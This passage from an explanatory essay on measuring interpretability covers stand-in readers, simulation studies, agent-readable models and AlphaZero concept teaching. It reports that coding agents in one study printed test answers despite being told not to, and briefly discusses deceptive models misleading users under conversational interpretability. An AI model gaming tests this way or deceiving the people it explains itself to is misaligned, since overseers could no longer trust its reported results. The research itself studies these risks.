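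The experiment with the random network shows that such questions can reveal differences that ordinary test cases miss. Besides training the student, Dubiński and colleagues fitted a steering vector directly to the task. On ordinary test cases, the two explained 38% and 39% of the variation. They then added one half to every input, which gave values between the whole numbers used in training. The student still explained 29% of the variation, but the steering vector explained only 11%.

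Changing the measure solves the receptionist's case but not the problem with distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs, so the trained network can score very well on fidelity. Questions about outputs also can't settle every question about reasons. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. Someone who believes it multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result will predict its output correctly for every n but be wrong about how it works. Enough counterfactual questions will reveal whether a reader knows the reasons if "reasons" means only which inputs matter and how, but if it means the steps of the calculation, someone has to look inside the program.

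The fixed hypothesis class offers more protection against distillation, but only if people can read the models in that class. A short decision tree is still short and readable, whatever it learns from a neural network. Fixing the class gives no such protection when it contains every network of a certain design. The student that learned to count letters and the one that learned to prefer wolves both kept their original design.

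Even a readable target model shows only what it has learned about the task. If the clinic replaced its receptionist with a decision tree with a single question, that question might well be whether the appointment is on a Monday. Anyone could read that tree, but it would give them the wrong idea of how the clinic's model works.

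## Can a machine-learning model stand in for human readers?

To compare several explanations fairly, the clinic would need several receptionists. Each could try only one explanation, because she would remember it when she saw the next, and the clinic would have to pay them all. Researchers have the same problem, so many of them give the explanation to a machine-learning model and measure how well it predicts what the complex model does. A model that replaces people in this way is a stand-in reader. (If the explanation is for an AI system in the first place, the model is simply the intended reader.)

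Using models as stand-in readers allows much larger tests. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared six kinds of explanation for three language models on 1,204 questions, a total of 21,672 predictions with an explanation. An earlier study of theirs tested 28 human volunteers. A language model can also answer the same question with and without an explanation, with no memory of the first attempt, which suits a before-and-after measure like δ.

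These tests try to measure what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Utility depends on the user, so a stand-in's score is useful only if we can learn something about people from it.

### What a valid stand-in has to match

A model is a valid stand-in for human readers only if explanations that help the model also help people. If the evaluator wants to use the model to choose between explanations, those that help the model more must also help people more.

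Suppose a bank wants to explain its fraud model to its investigators. It can give them a list of the model's 400 weights or tell them in one sentence that the model flags transfers to accounts less than a week old. A stand-in reader gets a δ of 0.1 with the list and 0.6 with the sentence. The investigators also get 0.6 with the sentence, but they get 1 with the list because they can do nothing with it. A bank that relied on the stand-in would therefore give them the list, even though the sentence works better for them.

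An evaluator who only wants to discard hopeless explanations before a trial with people can use a model as a stand-in if explanations that don't help the model don't help people either. Even this condition can fail, because people can learn from an analogy that a model trained on tables of numbers can't use. Simple models also aren't lower bounds on human complexity, so the evaluator can't safely infer that an explanation that helps the model will help people. The model therefore has to be compared with people at least once, on similar tasks and with similar explanations.

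### Students and neurons

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student receives the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test. A student that had learned from the explanations would imitate the teacher better on new cases than one trained only on the teacher's answers.

An explanation can give away the answer, as the bank's did by beginning with "refused". Pruthi and colleagues withheld the explanations during the test, so their student had to learn something from them that applied to new cases.

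This prevents copying but doesn't make the student resemble a person. A model can learn from text in ways that people can't. For example, the student in the previous section got better at counting letters after training on unrelated replies.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of single neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what seemed to activate a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. It then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of a new text, and the researchers scored the description by comparing these predictions with the real responses. For example, if a neuron responds to names of relatives, a description that says so should make its responses easy to predict. The score measures how useful the description is to GPT-4, and doesn't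 show whether a person could make the same predictions.

### Trained agents compared with people

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared their stand-ins directly with people. For each kind of explanation, they trained a separate model, which they call an agent, on the information a participant would see, then tested it on new cases.

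They used three tasks. The first was forward simulation. The second was counterfactual reasoning, in which the reader predicts whether the complex model's output would rise if a particular input were increased. In the third, the reader has to detect whether the complex model was trained on faulty data, in which 10% of the people earning over $50,000 had their age replaced by the average age, 38.

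The human results for forward simulation came from a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 20 to each condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

The explanations included LIME, which was used in the book-review example, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The δ values below are calculated from the accuracies, with accuracy without an explanation as the "before". The agents had 1,000 training examples in the first two tasks. In the third task, each question covered 1,000 cases.

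| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy | δ for agent | δ for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% | – | – |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 60.3% | 48.6% | – | – |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 0.01 | 0.60 |
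| Data fault | None | 67.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 0.00 | 0.55 |

On every task, the explanation that helped people most was also the best, or tied for best, for the agent. For both people and the agent, LIME was far ahead on the counterfactual questions, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on the data fault. These differences were statistically significant for people. The evidence from forward simulation is weaker, because the margins of error for people are 7 to 9 percentage points and overlap.

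The small differences did not carry over to people. SHAP and GAM helped the agent slightly on the counterfactual questions, but people who saw them did slightly, though not significantly, worse than people who saw no explanation. A positive SHAP score for an input doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the output, but people can easily read it that way. An agent that trains on 1,000 examples can learn how to use the scores, whereas people may have relied on this mistaken reading. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not generalise to people.

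The agent's δ is also a poor predictor of how much people will gain. With LIME, the agent made almost no mistakes on the counterfactual questions, while people still got 31% of them wrong. The agent's extra practice can't fully explain this gap, since an agent with just 16 training examples was right 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think many participants learned to use LIME and others didn't, and testing a single agent doesn't show how much readers will vary.

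Chen and colleagues present their agents as a way to prepare for human studies, not replace them, and used the agents this way themselves. With SHAP, the agent detected the data fault 63% of the time when each question covered one case, 84% with ten cases and 99.8% with 100. The researchers therefore gave their human participants plots of 1,000 cases. Showing people one case at a time would probably have made SHAP look useless.

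### Language models compared with people

An agent has to be trained for each task, but a general language model can read the explanation without that training. Hong and Roth (January 2026) tested such models alongside people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The explanations were the reasons language models gave for their answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, one model said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The reader then had to predict that model's answer to a follow-up question, which was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone changed them to the size, shape and weight of pins.

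The 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, for a δ of about 0.95. That is roughly 15 more right answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance or to seeing the questions a second time. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Judging by these gains, the explanations look many times more useful than they were to the volunteers.

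Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to answer every question. The language models could decline, and a declined question counted as wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo's results for one set of follow-up questions, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, show what this does:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 56.6% | 91.4% |
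| Correct, of those answered | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct, of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The explanation raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 33 points, mostly because the model declined fewer questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 69.3% to 85.0%, or about 16 points. That is still far more than the gain for people, who went from 46% to 47% on follow-up questions from the same source.

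The pattern of gains across question types didn't match either. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-up questions that included an extra fact as context. With GPT-4's explanations, both language models gained least on these questions, and GPT-4.1 gained less than 2 points because it was already right about 80% of the time. There were only 100 human answers for each question type, so the order of people's gains by question type is uncertain, but these results don't support using either model to predict it.

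GPT-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's figures for GPT-4.1 average 57%, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in. Both models are now old, and newer ones may agree with people more often or less often.

The volunteers' written comments also show how an explanation can hurt. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe people who were right without the explanation but changed their answer because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Measuring only accuracy would miss the growth in confidence, which matters if people are supposed to catch a system's mistakes.

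### How a simulator bypasses the explanation

A stand-in reader may also score well without using the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative by looking only at the first sentence, and is right on 90 of 100 reviews. An evaluator gives a language model an explanation of the classifier and asks it to predict the classifier's 100 labels.

The language model can predict the target model's answers without using the explanation, by judging for itself whether each reviewer liked the film. If it judges every review correctly, it matches the target model on 90 of them. It would also score 90% with a false or irrelevant explanation. An evaluator who looks only at the score would conclude that the explanation is excellent, or, when comparing several explanations, that they are all equally good.

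The explanation can make a difference only for the ten reviews the model gets wrong. A reader who knows that the model stops after the first sentence could predict those mistakes. An ordinary test set contains too few such mistakes to affect the score much, and a better model makes even fewer.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing test cases so that the complex model gets half right and half wrong. A reader who always gives the true answer then scores only 50%. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used this design to re-examine ConSim, a test that some of them had published the year before. They used six collections of texts, including film reviews and short biographies. Their main stand-in for human readers was Qwen-3.5-9B, and they repeated part of the work with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

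In one condition, the stand-in got only a description of the task and the names of the classes. It saw no explanation and no examples of what the complex model had predicted, yet it scored above 0.7 on several of the collections. Its score s is the average of its agreement with the complex model on the cases that model gets right, r, and on those it gets wrong, w:

s = ½r + ½w

Since r can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 means that w is at least 0.4. The stand-in therefore made at least 40% of the complex model's mistakes without any information about that model, probably because the same texts mislead both. For example, either might classify a dentist's biography that mentions a lot of operations as a surgeon's. Balancing the test set prevents a stand-in from scoring well through accuracy alone, but it can still raise its score by making the same mistakes as the complex model.

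Explanations added little to these scores. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that gave important concepts, scores for individual words, or written reasons. The average gains were small with Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, and the pattern reversed with Llama. The content of the explanation often made no difference. For a model that tells dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method linked dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a concept that counts against being a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

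Telling the stand-in to imitate the complex model, even when it disagreed with that model, didn't solve the problem and generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in was less able to work out the answer by itself.

The explanations may have contained little that was useful, so Poché and colleagues don't claim that the stand-ins ignored them. They tested only models that had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of an explanation, but they would also be better at solving the task without it.

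One attempted fix is to hide the names of the classes. The stand-in has to answer "Class 0" or "Class 1", so knowing that a biography describes a surgeon is no longer enough. But an explanation can reveal which class is which. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that names the predicted class as the concept behind the prediction, such as "this is Class 0 because of surgeon". It contains no information about how the complex model works, but it beat every real method. Hiding the names in the explanation as well would not fully solve this, since a synonym such as "operating theatre" could still reveal the class.

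### What the controls rule out

A run without the explanation shows how much the reader could do anyway. δ includes this control by definition, but evaluators who report only a final score leave it out. The two runs should differ only in the explanation. If the run with the explanation also includes 20 examples of the complex model's predictions, the run without it needs the same 20. Otherwise, the explanation's measured benefit will include any benefit from the examples. This control can't show why an explanation helped, so it doesn't detect leaked labels.

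A misleading explanation tests whether the reader uses the content. In the film example, the evaluator could falsely say that the model uses only the last sentence. A reader that relies on this claim should do worse than with no explanation. If its score stays the same, it is probably ignoring the explanation. If the false explanation helps as much as the true one, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation's claims about the model. The test is less clear if the reader detects that the explanation is false, for example because it contradicts examples of the model's predictions.

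The June 2026 study by Hong and Roth includes two related controls. Three complex models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, standing in for human readers, received a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Some explanations were *feature attributions*, which identify the sentence or word that most influenced the answer. Others were reasons the model itself had written.

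The researchers also repeated the test for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as the stand-in, and with a small student model, as Pruthi and colleagues did. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched Llama's answers, in percentage points.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
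| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Sentence and most influential word | 8.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Sentence and word, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Replacing the most influential sentence with a random one from the passage reduced GPT-5-mini's gain from 16.9 points to 4.5, so about three quarters of the gain depended on seeing the most influential sentence.

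The other control was to explain one model's answers with another model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept 79% to 98% of the gain. For instance, GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's answers improved by 22.8 points with Qwen's reasoning and 24.0 with Llama's own. Most of what the reasoning conveyed was therefore about the passage and the questions rather than the particular model.

The test setup may have contributed to this. The researchers describe the stand-in as having the passage, but the prompts in their appendix don't include it. If GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, an explanation that quoted or summarised it could directly supply the answer to the next question. A person who had the passage would gain much less from the same explanation.

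Using several stand-ins guards against the quirks of any one model. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked the six explanations in the same order, although the sentence helped GPT-5-mini four times as much as it helped DeepSeek-R1. But two stand-ins can agree because they share a shortcut. In Poché and colleagues' tests, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same predictions about 85% of the time, whether or not those predictions were closely related to the explanation.

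The trained student is a stricter check because it has no explanation to consult during the test. It learned nothing useful from the influential sentences, which suggests that GPT-5-mini used them for the question at hand rather than to learn about Llama. The ranking of explanations also changed for another complex model, Mistral. When the student learned to imitate it, justifications written after the answer added 4.3 points and step-by-step reasoning added only 3.3, whereas the two had been about equally useful to the language models in the January study.

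Using a weaker simulator leaves more room for an explanation to help, because a strong one may already be near its best without it. In the January study, GPT-4.1 gained very little from explanations when the follow-up question included extra context, while GPT-3.5-turbo gained more than 20 points. But if a weak simulator doesn't improve, the explanation may be bad or the simulator may be unable to follow it. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that did worse with explanations in the September study, also agreed less with the complex models, and Poché and colleagues suspect that limited ability was part of the reason.

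Poché and colleagues recommend that experiments with hidden class names include, for comparison, an explanation that only leaks the label. If a real explanation scores no better, its score is no evidence that it gives any information about the complex model. They also recommend using more cases that the complex model gets wrong, and tasks that a language model can't easily solve from its training alone.

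These controls can establish that a stand-in used an explanation and that the explanation contained information about the complex model. They can't show that people would benefit from it, because even the bank's list of 400 weights would pass them all.

### When to test people

Stand-in readers are most useful early on, when there are many candidate explanations and some contain almost nothing relevant. Chen and colleagues' results support using a trained agent to find large differences and to decide how much information to show. The support for using general language models is weaker, because in the only direct comparison here, their agreement with people was not far above chance.

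An evaluator can check a stand-in against human readers before relying on it for a particular task. The bank could choose four explanations that range from very good to useless, test them on a group of its investigators, and see whether the stand-in ranks the explanations in the same order. If it does, the bank has some reason to use it for similar explanations of the same fraud model. The bank would need to check again before using the stand-in in place of customers, who know less about fraud and have less time.

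Detecting small differences between conditions requires a large trial with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 63% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need more than 9,000 independent answers in each condition. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take only about 90 per condition. A machine-learning model can easily produce 9,000 answers, but they would give a precise measurement of the model's performance rather than that of human readers.

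People are also needed when the result depends on traits the stand-in doesn't share, such as limited memory, fatigue or misplaced confidence. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers, who have to stay alert to the risk of trusting a system too much. An explanation that made them much more confident but hardly more accurate, as in the January study, could make them worse at that job, and measuring a stand-in's accuracy would not reveal the harm.

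## What changes when the reader is an AI system, or a superhuman one?

The bank might want to explain its fraud model only to a language model that checks the flagged transfers. That language model is then the intended reader, so it doesn't matter whether its results carry over to people. The list of 400 weights, which was useless to the investigators, could be the better explanation.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed statistical models to be read by agents, which here means language models that write and run code to answer questions about a dataset. These agents mostly use tools built for people, and many of those tools present their results as charts, which can be difficult for an agent to parse.

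### Models that agents can read

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests. In each one, they generated data from a known formula, fitted a model to the data and printed the fitted model as text. A language model, usually GPT-4o, received only the text and a question with a checkable answer. For example, one printout gives a linear equation with weights of 2.98, 1.97 and 0.03 and a constant of 0.01. The question is what the equation predicts when the first input is 2 and the others are 0, and the answer is 5.97.

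In other tests, the reader has to work out which input matters most, how the prediction responds to a change, or what input would produce a given prediction. GPT-4o failed a question of this last kind about the same equation, although the equation contains everything needed to answer it. The data are invented, so a reader can't get the numbers from general knowledge, as stand-in readers often can with film reviews or biographies. It can still guess some answers, such as whether an effect is positive.

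The share of tests passed is the model's agent interpretability score. The researchers had coding agents (Claude Code and Codex) search for models that were accurate and easy to read. Each agent repeatedly rewrote the program that fits and prints a model, then measured the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on 43 of the tests. Nine runs produced 467 models. The scores below come from the other 157 tests, which the researchers held back to check the results.

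| Model | Average accuracy rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large pre-trained neural network | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary least squares, the standard linear model | 0.60 or worse | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM, one of the evolved models | 0.19 | 0.71 |

HingeEBM nearly matches the neural network's accuracy and is as readable as the linear model, partly because it prints something simpler than what it computes. It can fit a bent line to an input and use that line for predictions, but it prints only a single slope. The printout is therefore a simplified explanation of the model, and an agent that relies on it may be wrong where the line bends sharply.

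The score also depends on the agent having only the printed text. An agent that can run code could get any prediction it wanted from TabPFN by running it, so TabPFN's 0.17 shows only how little GPT-4o could learn from that text.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between the new scores and the old. This matters because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the intended readers, the models that later used the evolved tools.

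The researchers had told the coding agents not to write out the answers to the tests, but several of the evolved models printed them anyway. These models did well on the 43 tests and much worse on the 157 that the coding agents had not seen. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65.

### What the agents gained

A pass rate is not a δ, because it has no earlier score to compare against. Singh and colleagues came closer to measuring a δ using BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. Four agents analysed the data first with standard tools, then with those tools plus a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared their work with the experts' and marked it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

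The average mark rose by 73% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex. The agents with weaker language models gained the most, but the same gain in marks is a larger percentage when the starting mark is low. The paper gives enough detail to calculate a δ for one dataset, on mortgages, if we take the distance from a perfect 10 as the error.

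| Agent | Mark before | Mark after | Gain in mark | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 8.6 | 87% | 0.26 |
| Claude Code | 5.9 | 7.8 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Codex | 7.2 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.71 |

The order is the same by either measure, so room to improve isn't the only reason the weaker agents gained more on this dataset. HingeEBM printed a slope for every input, which showed the agents that gender had a small effect. But the researchers picked this dataset to illustrate a success, so results on the other twelve may differ.

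The researchers also pointed the agents to two existing packages of interpretable models, to check whether they had improved just because the prompt drew attention to a package. The two Copilot agents' scores barely changed. Codex's score rose by almost 3%, so the prompt might account for about a third of its gain. We can't tell from these controls how much of the rest came from readability, because some of the new models were also more accurate than the standard ones.

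The evolved models tend to have printouts of limited length, for example because they use only a few inputs or a shallow tree. Established models whose printouts grow with the data were among the hardest for GPT-4o to read. People would probably welcome short printouts too, but Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people and leave that question to future user studies.

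### A superhuman target model

Dhurandhar and colleagues give no example of a superhuman target model. The formula accepts one, but δ becomes less useful.

Like the specialist who reads X-rays, a superhuman reader may have little left to improve. Suppose it gets one case in 10,000 wrong, and an explanation halves that rate. Then δ is 0.5, the same as for a trainee whose error rate falls from 40% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the trainee's improvement, an observer needs about 80 independent cases before the explanation and 80 after it. For the same chance of detecting the superhuman reader's improvement, the observer needs about 470,000 before and 470,000 after.

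The measure fails when the reader already makes no mistakes. If the reader still makes none afterwards, the condition becomes 0 ≤ δ · 0, which holds even when δ is 0, so a blank page would get the best possible score. If the reader makes a single mistake afterwards, no value of δ satisfies the condition.

Superhuman readers aren't necessarily perfect. A chess program can beat every living person and still lose to a better program. An observer can also choose a task that is difficult even for a superhuman reader.

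Being good at a task is also different from being good at using explanations. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person, but it can't process English text. A page of written advice that could teach a child something about chess therefore has a δ of 1 for AlphaZero.

Suppose instead that a reader could follow anything. Its hypothesis class would contain every function, so the requirement to stay within the class would rule nothing out. The complex model's full list of weights would be a usable explanation, because the reader could use them to run the model and copy its answers. If the reader is wrong 10% of the time and the complex model 2%, copying gives a δ of 0.2, whether the complex model is a one-page rule list or a network with a trillion weights. Any complex model more accurate than this reader is interpretable relative to it, and δ mostly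 reflects the model's accuracy.

Such a reader would also not need explanations if it had the weights, because it could work out for itself anything a teacher could derive from them. This is the limiting case of usable information, where restating something more clearly doesn't help.

Every real reader has limited time and memory. Even a machine a million times faster than a person can't break a good cipher by trying every key. Such a machine might easily follow every network that exists today but struggle with one as large as itself. Interpretability relative to this reader would be almost trivial for small systems but not for large ones.

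The theory of Barbiero and colleagues requires that the user can tractably reason about the model, and that each concept means the same thing to the user as it does in the model. The theory suggests that a faster reader would relax only the first requirement, which comes from the user's limited computing power. If a model's "risk" means the chance of a loss and the reader takes it to mean the size of the loss, the reader will reach the wrong conclusion however fast it is, unless it also checks what the model's "risk" responds to.

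### Who marks the answers?

A person could in principle judge how much a superhuman reader has learned, like the parent in the classroom analogy, but only if someone or something can determine which answers are right.

In some fields, it is possible to check work that is beyond any person. A game has a winner, and a simple program can check each step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. It is much harder to check whether an economic policy was the best one available, because nobody can see how the alternatives would have turned out.

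If people mark the answers by their own judgement, an improvement can look like a decline. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recall the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was surprising compared with how top players usually play, and AlphaGo won the game. Suppose an observer tests a Go program on 100 positions, counts every move that professionals would not choose as an error, and finds 10 errors. An explanation then teaches the program better moves in five positions where it used to agree with the professionals. The observer now counts 15 errors, so δ is 15/10 = 1.5, although the program has become stronger.

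The observer can always measure fidelity instead. Even if nobody knows the best policy, the observer can ask the reader to predict which policy the complex model will recommend, then run the model to check the prediction. But this can't show whether the recommendation is right.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In chess, a superhuman system's choices are a good guide to the right answer, so researchers can test whether people learn from them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero was the complex model, and the target models were first a neural network and then people.

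They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took two sets of examples, such as the line of play AlphaZero selected and weaker lines it had evaluated, and searched for a direction along which the first set always scored higher than the second. This is a convex optimisation problem, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

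A direction found this way may not correspond to anything a player could learn, so the researchers filtered the candidates. For each one, they picked positions that illustrated it well and used them to train a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have the concept. If the student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions that involved the concept, the researchers counted the concept as teachable. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

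The researchers also filtered for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between people and keeping concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. Without this step, they might have taught grandmasters concepts the grandmasters already knew.

Four grandmasters took part in the final study. According to Hewitt and colleagues, all four have won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's chess. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. Next they studied similar positions with AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

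This is encouraging because these players had very little left to learn from other people. However, there were only four of them, and each could solve only a limited number of positions. Suppose a player has an even chance of finding the right move in any position and learns nothing. With ten positions before and ten after, the player would still find at least two more right moves the second time in about a quarter of trials, by chance alone. The players may also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style in general, without learning the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's choices in unrelated positions would help separate these two explanations.

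The test counts a move as correct if AlphaZero would play it, so it measures fidelity to AlphaZero. Since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, players who agree with it more often should usually play better. But a player can find the right move for the wrong reason, and the score would not reveal this.

The student network stood in for a human reader, but Schut and colleagues caution that machines and people may differ in what they can learn. The student was also an earlier version of its teacher, an advantage no grandmaster has. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a shared starting point let language models pick up traits from numbers that meant nothing to people. A shared starting point could similarly help a chess network learn from positions in which a person would see no pattern. The filter could also have removed concepts that a person would have understood but the student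 couldn't learn from the examples provided.

### Models as teachers

The grandmasters learned from examples and had nobody to ask. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach people directly, through conversation. Been Kim is an author of this paper, the AlphaZero study and the paper on vocabulary, so the three share many ideas. ("Agentic" has a different meaning here than it does for Singh and colleagues. Their agent is the reader, whereas here the agent is the teacher and a person is the reader.)

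Kim and colleagues call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative to help the user over several turns of conversation. The model builds a picture of what the user knows, which helps the user build a more accurate picture of the model. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" with puzzles chosen for that player, who can ask questions along the way.

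Conversation makes δ harder to measure. Every reader of a printed rule list gets the same information, so an observer can test the list on fifty people and average the results. In a conversation, the information depends on what the reader says, so each person would get a different lesson. The observer can still treat the teacher's whole way of conducting conversations as the procedure, but would need to test many more people to learn how well it works. Kim and colleagues point out that having the human entangled in the loop makes experiments hard to control and reproduce. They suggest that language models could sometimes replace the human, which would bring back the problems of stand-in readers.

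A teacher that knows its student well can also mislead that student more effectively. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable if a model is deceptive, and think that inspecting the model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two. Researchers would question a model while altering parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can observe directly. In 2025, they considered most advanced models largely cooperative and saw this as a reason to start learning from them soon.

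Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. But the summary may not help someone who wasn't there, since the conversation was tailored to one person.

Kim and colleagues define success as a person understanding the model better. They value this understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will fall behind as models improve, but they also want evidence from real tasks, such as whether developers find faults in a model faster. A grandmaster who found more of AlphaZero's moves would count as a success to the extent that she could also predict its moves in other positions. A high score from an AI reader would count only as a rough preliminary test.

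### New words for machine concepts

The name "super_chess_37" reflects the proposal by Hewitt and colleagues that people need new words to understand AI systems. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers once found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out.

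The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers trained only the numbers for each new word, using examples of preferred responses, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word stood for a human idea of how long a response should be, and another for the diversity of responses. Using these words in ordinary requests changed the model's responses accordingly. A third word stood for the model's own idea of a good response.

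The words for length and diversity each communicate a human concept to a language model, so the language model is the target model, and its responses show whether it has learned the word. The third word is meant to communicate a machine's concept to people. This is harder to test because it requires finding out whether people who have seen the word in use can predict which responses the model will rate as good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

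Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a new concept by combining existing words instead of coining a new one. But they point out how hard it would be to talk about buildings if we had to describe a house every time instead of naming it. The limits of human memory support this point, since a concept with a familiar name may count as a single item, as a familiar fault does for an engineer.

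This complicates the requirement that the hypothesis class stay the same. If a person's class contains only the ideas she can express with the words she already has, learning a new word takes her outside it, so the lesson doesn't meet the requirement. If the class contains everything she is capable of believing, as it did for the factory engineer, we can't use it to identify which ideas she is ready to learn now. But Hewitt and colleagues say a good new word has to refer to something just beyond the learner's current understanding, which is one reason for teaching AlphaZero's concepts to champions rather than beginners.

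A good word must also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations. Hewitt and colleagues therefore doubt that a complete map of a network's parts would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and they still don't fully understand how it works.

Others expect the problem to go away as larger models become more like people. Hewitt and colleagues think this may have seemed true while machines were approaching human ability, but that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen again once machines surpass people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found some evidence for such a gap within a single network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They could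 detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers. The early layers are closest to the board position, so some of this decline might occur even in a network that used much the same chess concepts as people.

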